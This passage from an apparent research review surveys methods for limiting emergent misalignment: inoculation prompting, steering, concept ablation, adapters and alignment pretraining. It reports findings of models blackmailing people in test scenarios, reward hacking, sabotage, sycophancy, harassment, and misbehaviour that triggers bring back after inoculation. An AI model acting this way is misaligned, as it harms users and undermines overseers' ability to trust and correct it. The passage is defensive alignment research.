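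This design is close to the one Warstadt and colleagues used with RoBERTa, which varied the earlier training stage and kept the later one the same. The result supports the claim that what a model learns before fine-tuning affects how it acts in situations that fine-tuning leaves open. But documents about Claude's values also teach the model what its developer wants, so the effect need not come from a disposition that became easier to extract.

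OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much weaker effect from a similar experiment. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AIs make good choices, another on 230,000 in which AIs make bad choices, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

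On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the third copy. On agentic tests, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment at all may matter more than whether the AIs in the text behave well. The researchers did not control for test awareness. They also used only one type of document, and unlike Anthropic's documents, theirs did not describe the model's own character. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

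In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers applied the usual supervised fine-tuning (training on written answers) to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These models scored about the same on safety tests as the released ones, so later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to add little to Gemini's scores on these tests.

The other study, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, held the pretrained model fixed and varied the source of the fine-tuning answers. Researchers fine-tuned pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model blackmailed people in a test scenario and doubted that the year was 2026. These traits largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers or with answers from two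 other companies' models. Pretraining therefore did not determine either trait in Gemini, and the fine-tuning answers mattered most. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly say the model is wrong, depended little on the source of the answers but fell when the prompts changed. Pretrained Gemini also showed more of this trait than pretrained Olmo when both were fine-tuned on the same Olmo data, so the starting model seems to matter there.

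The researchers found 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play. Gemini's answers to those prompts were enough to produce blackmail even when Olmo's answers covered the rest. Replacing only those answers with Olmo's prevented the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind reports that related behavior from the remaining data seems to make up for the dropped examples, but the researchers say it isn't clear why. The model may generalize from milder examples of the behavior, or it may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant it should be. The ambiguous-label experiments suggest that dropping examples may also leave open how to behave in role-play, while replacing them shows the model what to do.

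The earlier stage may matter most for how long safety training lasts. de la Fuente and Conmy took two public versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a philosophy intended to reduce self-interested misbehavior. One had only been fine-tuned on example answers, while the other had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. They then trained both further on harmless, unrelated prompts with answers the models themselves had written. At their worst points, the first model had lost 88% of its improvement on agentic tests and the second had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a related experiment, harmless examples also eroded the good behavior when they came after the safety training. When the researchers mixed them in from the start, the model kept both its good behavior and most of its accuracy on science questions.

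## Interventions that change which solution is easiest

If a model adopts whichever rule pretraining made easiest to use, making a rule easier or harder to use should change what the model learns from the same labels. Several groups have tried this on language models, mostly to stop the effects of narrow fine-tuning from spreading beyond the training task.

In the earlier example of the diagonal network from Anguita and colleagues, pretraining gave the spurious feature a weight of 4 and the target feature a weight of 1, and the two features always occurred together in fine-tuning. The table illustrates what to expect from different changes by showing the solution the network reaches after each one.

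| Change | Final spurious weight | Final target weight | Similar method for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | ordinary fine-tuning |
| Add an example with only the spurious feature, labeled 0 | 0 | 1 | mixing in good answers |
| Remove the spurious feature during fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | concept ablation |
| During fine-tuning only, add 0.8 to the output whenever the spurious feature is present | 0.16 | 0.04 | inoculation |
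| Swap the pretrained weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | changing the pretraining text |

Of these interventions, only adding an example changes the fine-tuning data. In the inoculation row, the temporary addition supplies most of the required output, so the network has only 0.2 left to learn, which it splits between the two features in the usual ratio of 4 to 1. As a result, it learns very little of either the spurious feature or the target feature. This is a worst case, because both features feed a single output. A language model can show a wanted trait and an unwanted one in different parts of its answer, so it may be able to learn the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

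### Adding good examples

Good answers mixed into a bad dataset act as disambiguating examples and reduce broad misalignment on the usual test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what the model learns instead by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

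The ordinary recipes ruled out "always do harm", but they fit "poison fish dishes" and "do harm when fish or the sea comes up" equally well. The model partly learned the second, broader rule. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' extra training pairs moved BERT away from one shortcut but still allowed another.

The cue can also be the answer's format. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, and GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the usual questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful chats after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, lowered the rate with the Python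 instruction to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged and adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. Developers then use the model without that request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) discovered the method independently.

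Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model went on to use Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. When they kept the same answers but added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish without capitals.

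They tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from all three. The models still showed the narrow behavior without the prompt, so they had learned something close to the narrow rule, which Soligo and colleagues needed a KL penalty to produce.

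Wichers and colleagues studied cases where the training data teach a useful skill and a bad habit together.

| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 7 billion weights | writing Python code | writing code that passes only the visible test | two of four instructions led to more correct solutions than before training, although every training example was a hack |
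| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | rating restaurant reviews | giving high ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | finding greatest common divisors | agreeing with a user's wrong answer | most instructions that presented the user as correct reduced agreement, often with a small loss of math accuracy |
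| Qwen 2, 7 billion weights | writing persuasive replies on Reddit | insulting people | four of five instructions reduced harassment, and these replies were slightly more persuasive |

The review task most resembles the earlier experiments with ambiguous labels. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the pattern. The instructions that worked stated the shortcut, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The same claim about a different category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

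Inoculation has some drawbacks. The instruction to speak Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model. Applying inoculation to clean data did not significantly harm the skills that Wichers and colleagues measured, but in the Reddit task it made the model worse at following instructions in general. Two of the six models they tested became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. In early experiments on two of the tasks, inoculation also seemed less effective with longer training.

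Anthropic has used the method in its own reinforcement learning. After MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to sabotage and other misbehavior, they tried prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its own training answers, so a prompt that allows cheating can lead it to try cheating more often.

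### Why asking for bad behavior can limit its spread

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model. A model learns little from answers to which it already assigns high probability, just as it learns little from safety examples it already gets right. If the instruction raises the probability of a reckless answer from 0.05 to 0.9, the initial push toward that answer falls from 0.95 to 0.1. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

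Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a simple formula. Suppose we can score how strongly a model shows a trait from 0 to 100. Then

$$T_{\text{after}}=T_{\text{before}}+k\,(T^*-T_{\text{prompted}}).$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the scores before and after fine-tuning, measured without the instruction. $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the score before fine-tuning with the instruction, and $T^*$ is the level the training data reward. $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

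If a hypothetical trait scores 5 before training and 85 in the training data, and $k$ is 1, ordinary fine-tuning raises the score to 85. An instruction that brings out the trait at 25 leads to a final score of 65, and one that brings it out at 75 leads to 15. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that training reaches the rewarded level exactly.

An instruction that blocks an unwanted trait can also block one the developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. An instruction to be brief prevented almost all of the brevity and kept nearly all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful blocked the empathy too. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction already brought out some empathy and left less to learn.

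If the account is right, the instructions that bring out the behavior most strongly before training should work best. In four of five cases, the correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 coding task, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they worked better than giving a safety instruction only at test time. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the meaning of the instruction mattered even though the model did not act on it before training. The formula can't explain this. For Mixtral, including an example of a cheating solution in the prompt also worked well, though it did not make the model cheat before training.

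Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution is correct reduced sycophancy, but "respond as if" was far less effective. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiments, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only being evil.

The most direct evidence that earlier training can determine what later training teaches comes from a two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first trained a Qwen2.5 model to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. In this second stage, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" inoculated it against capitals, but more weakly. These effects depended on what the model had learned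 about the two names in the first stage, because the second dataset does not contain that information. The RoBERTa experiments of Warstadt and colleagues support the same conclusion about earlier training.

However, an inoculation prompt changes both how easy a trait is to learn and what the examples imply about the assistant. If an assistant writes insecure code after being told to be malicious, the code is evidence of obedience. Without that instruction, the same code suggests that the assistant is malicious by default. Betley and colleagues trained a control model on examples in which users requested insecure code for teaching, which Tan and colleagues regard as a form of inoculation. Under both explanations, the instruction should reduce how far the trait spreads, so the success of inoculation prompting is not evidence for one over the other.

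### When the behavior returns

A rival account is that the model learns the bad behavior just as much but shows it only when the prompt resembles the training prompts. Riché and Warncke proposed this in 2026, and Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence for it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but benign prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

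In another experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question had a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers gave the instruction again at test time, the rate was near 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona fully, and only very similar prompts restored it, so the side effects vary considerably between inoculation prompts.

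Dubiński and colleagues also found a trace of this in models trained on insecure code that users had requested. When the test questions resembled the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model in the original control experiment.

The prompt's meaning matters, since any fixed prompt should work if it served only as a label for the training context. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt but did not mention the errors in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model also learns to associate bad behavior with the context, and the prompt's meaning may influence how strong that association is. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions and found more misalignment under related prompts when the training answers were less probable to the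 model. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, the original inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Whether a prompt brings back the behavior seems to depend on the model's representations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recover more of the behavior when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted recovery better than text similarity did. Negated instructions may work as triggers because a prompt with the opposite meaning can share much of its content with the original.

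Researchers have tried to make the trigger harder to activate. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with an invented label that the model has learned. None of 1,040 written system prompts put a Qwen model into the internal state that the label produces. For reward hacks, the method left fewer triggers than other kinds of inoculation prompting. It failed on two tasks from Wichers and colleagues. In the Reddit task, the label itself made most models harass people, and in the math task, the models agreed with wrong answers more often than after ordinary inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction to only part of the data. Leaving the instruction off bad answers increased leakage at every error rate tested, while adding it to clean answers made little difference. A developer using this method therefore has to find nearly all of the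 bad examples first.

### Steering, ablation and adapters

Researchers can also change the network during training without changing the text of any example. These methods test the account more cleanly because the evidence in the examples stays the same.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to build one from a written description of the trait. Researchers collect activations from two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and subtract the averages:

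$$v=\text{average}(h\mid\text{trait})-\text{average}(h\mid\text{no trait}).$$

Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models with a method they call preventative steering, which uses a vector $v$ for an unwanted trait. They compute a vector in each of several layers and keep the one that changes the model's behavior most when added. At each training step, they replace the activations $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is positive. This already shifts the model toward the trait, so the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data. They stop adding the vector after training.

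Steering away from the trait can backfire. Nadaf describes a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a model with 7 billion weights away from the persona direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while steering along a random direction of the same size lowered it. Each figure comes from a single run. The diagonal network behaves the same way. If we subtract 0.8 from the output during fine-tuning instead of adding it, the network has to make up 1.8, and the spurious weight ends at 1.44 instead of 0.8.

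Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, also in 2025. Researchers find the directions that represent an unwanted concept, then remove them from the activations during training, both when the model computes its answer and when the training procedure computes the weight changes. The model can't use the concept to lower its loss, so it has to fit the data another way. Nadaf removed the persona directions in a similar way, which eliminated the narrow behavior along with the broad one. So removing a feature teaches the alternative rule only if the model can still learn that rule without the feature.

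Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine setups where every answer showed a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, a Qwen2.5 model learned from bad advice about extreme sports in French, where French was the wanted trait and emergent misalignment the unwanted one. They added a new method, the inoculation adapter, which works in three steps:

1. Train a low-rank adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
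2. Freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real task while the first is attached.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

| Method | Average result in the nine setups |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | worst overall |
| Concept ablation | behind inoculation prompting and preventative steering |
| Inoculation prompting and preventative steering | best of the older methods |
| Inoculation adapter | strongest suppression, but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering |

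The margins of error were wide and the ranking varied between setups. The comparison also suits some methods better than others. A KL penalty limits all change outside the training data, which is useful when the only aim is to keep a behavior narrow. Here the wanted trait was supposed to spread, and the penalty hindered that.

The controls show that the content of the adapter matters. Training with a random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter that carried a different trait helped in several setups, but less, and it also reduced the wanted trait. The model may have learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached.

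Adapters also helped where inoculation prompts couldn't. In one setup, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position. The model couldn't write the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt couldn't elicit it and failed to keep the model from learning it. With an adapter trained on the cipher, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. Inoculation prompts therefore depend on abilities and associations the model already has from earlier training, whereas researchers can train a missing ability into an adapter first.

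Inoculation prompts also left triggers in the three setups that Riché and colleagues checked, where prompts that negated the instruction or shared its keywords brought the trait back. The plain inoculation adapter left no such triggers. Since developers discard the adapter, no prompt can recreate the condition the model trained in. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new triggers, which the researchers call weak evidence that none exist.

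Preventative steering and inoculation adapters thus change the outcome without changing the prompts or answers, as the account predicts. But they do so by reducing the training signal for the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues did not measure whether the trait was easier to extract than its competitor to begin with, so that question remains open. Concept ablation comes closer to changing extractability, because it makes one feature unavailable.

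### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can also change the pretrained model that fine-tuning starts from. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored training text with a reward model, a network that rates how well text fits human preferences, and trained a language model to predict text given its score. At test time, they could then ask for text with a good score. This method, called conditional training, reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, in which a model learns bad behavior and then has to unlearn it.

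Conditional training resembles inoculation prompting on a larger scale, because the model still learns from the bad text, but with a label attached. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that conditional training was the best of five methods, with two exceptions. Filtering out bad text gave better results on a coding benchmark, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text was more robust to attempts to provoke toxic answers. These experiments measured the text that models produce, so they do not test which rule a model learns from ambiguous fine-tuning data.

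Filtering can also remove dangerous knowledge, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents as a way to make the safeguards in open-weight models resist tampering. If someone fine-tunes a filtered model to give it a dangerous ability, the model has to learn it from scratch instead of reviving something it already represents. In the story experiment of Jain and colleagues, a model that had never seen plot twists learned them more slowly than one that had only suppressed them, but it eventually caught up. Filtering should therefore make a behavior slower to learn, but not impossible.

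In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in the pretraining data, then gave all their models the same post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). They pretrained four 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each. One saw ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the data with other text from the same collection. The last two saw ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

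They tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI chooses between building a successor that is loyal to its developers and one that is loyal to the AI's own goals. They wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the questions based on articles, but not for the questions based on textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
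|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good documents worked better than removing bad ones, just as replacing Gemini's role-play answers worked better than removing them. The good documents show what the AI chose and explain why it rejected the other action. The bad documents had a small effect that did not extend to the textbook questions.

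Post-training used more than 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, including safety examples. Afterward, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. Post-training narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25, so most of the effect survived. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. If so, making a feature easier to extract can help a developer train against it as well as spread it.

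The good documents also worked when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. The post-trained model then chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added the documents throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, so we can't tell how much of these smaller differences is due to chance.

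The size of the effect may also depend on the test. Every question offered a choice between two written actions. In a similar experiment, OpenAI found the expected effect on multiple-choice questions but not on agentic tests, whereas training on Anthropic's documents about Claude did reduce blackmail in an agentic test. Tice and colleagues note that their models are too small for agentic tests and that they did not try the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that large companies use.

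Since the fine-tuning data were the same for all four models, the differences must come from pretraining. The documents may have made a disposition to behave well easier to use, or they may have taught the model a fact about what AI assistants do, which it then applied when asked to act as one. Tice and colleagues did not measure how easily the models could detect either kind of behavior, so their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

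Another way to change the starting point, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune a finished model on harmless data before the narrow fine-tuning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four versions of this on GPT-4.1, and all four lowered the average misalignment that followed from training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Only one, which trained self-recognition, lowered it on every measure. With a Qwen2.5 model and risky financial advice, two versions that used correct answers from related subjects made misalignment worse than it was without the earlier fine-tuning. Training a model on good behavior in a subject therefore doesn't reliably protect it from bad examples in that subject.

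Alignment pretraining did not reduce emergent misalignment either when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrow harmful data. One possible reason is that the pretraining documents were about AIs, while the features that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment respond most strongly to morally questionable characters in general. Text about well-behaved AIs would then leave those features as easy to use as before.
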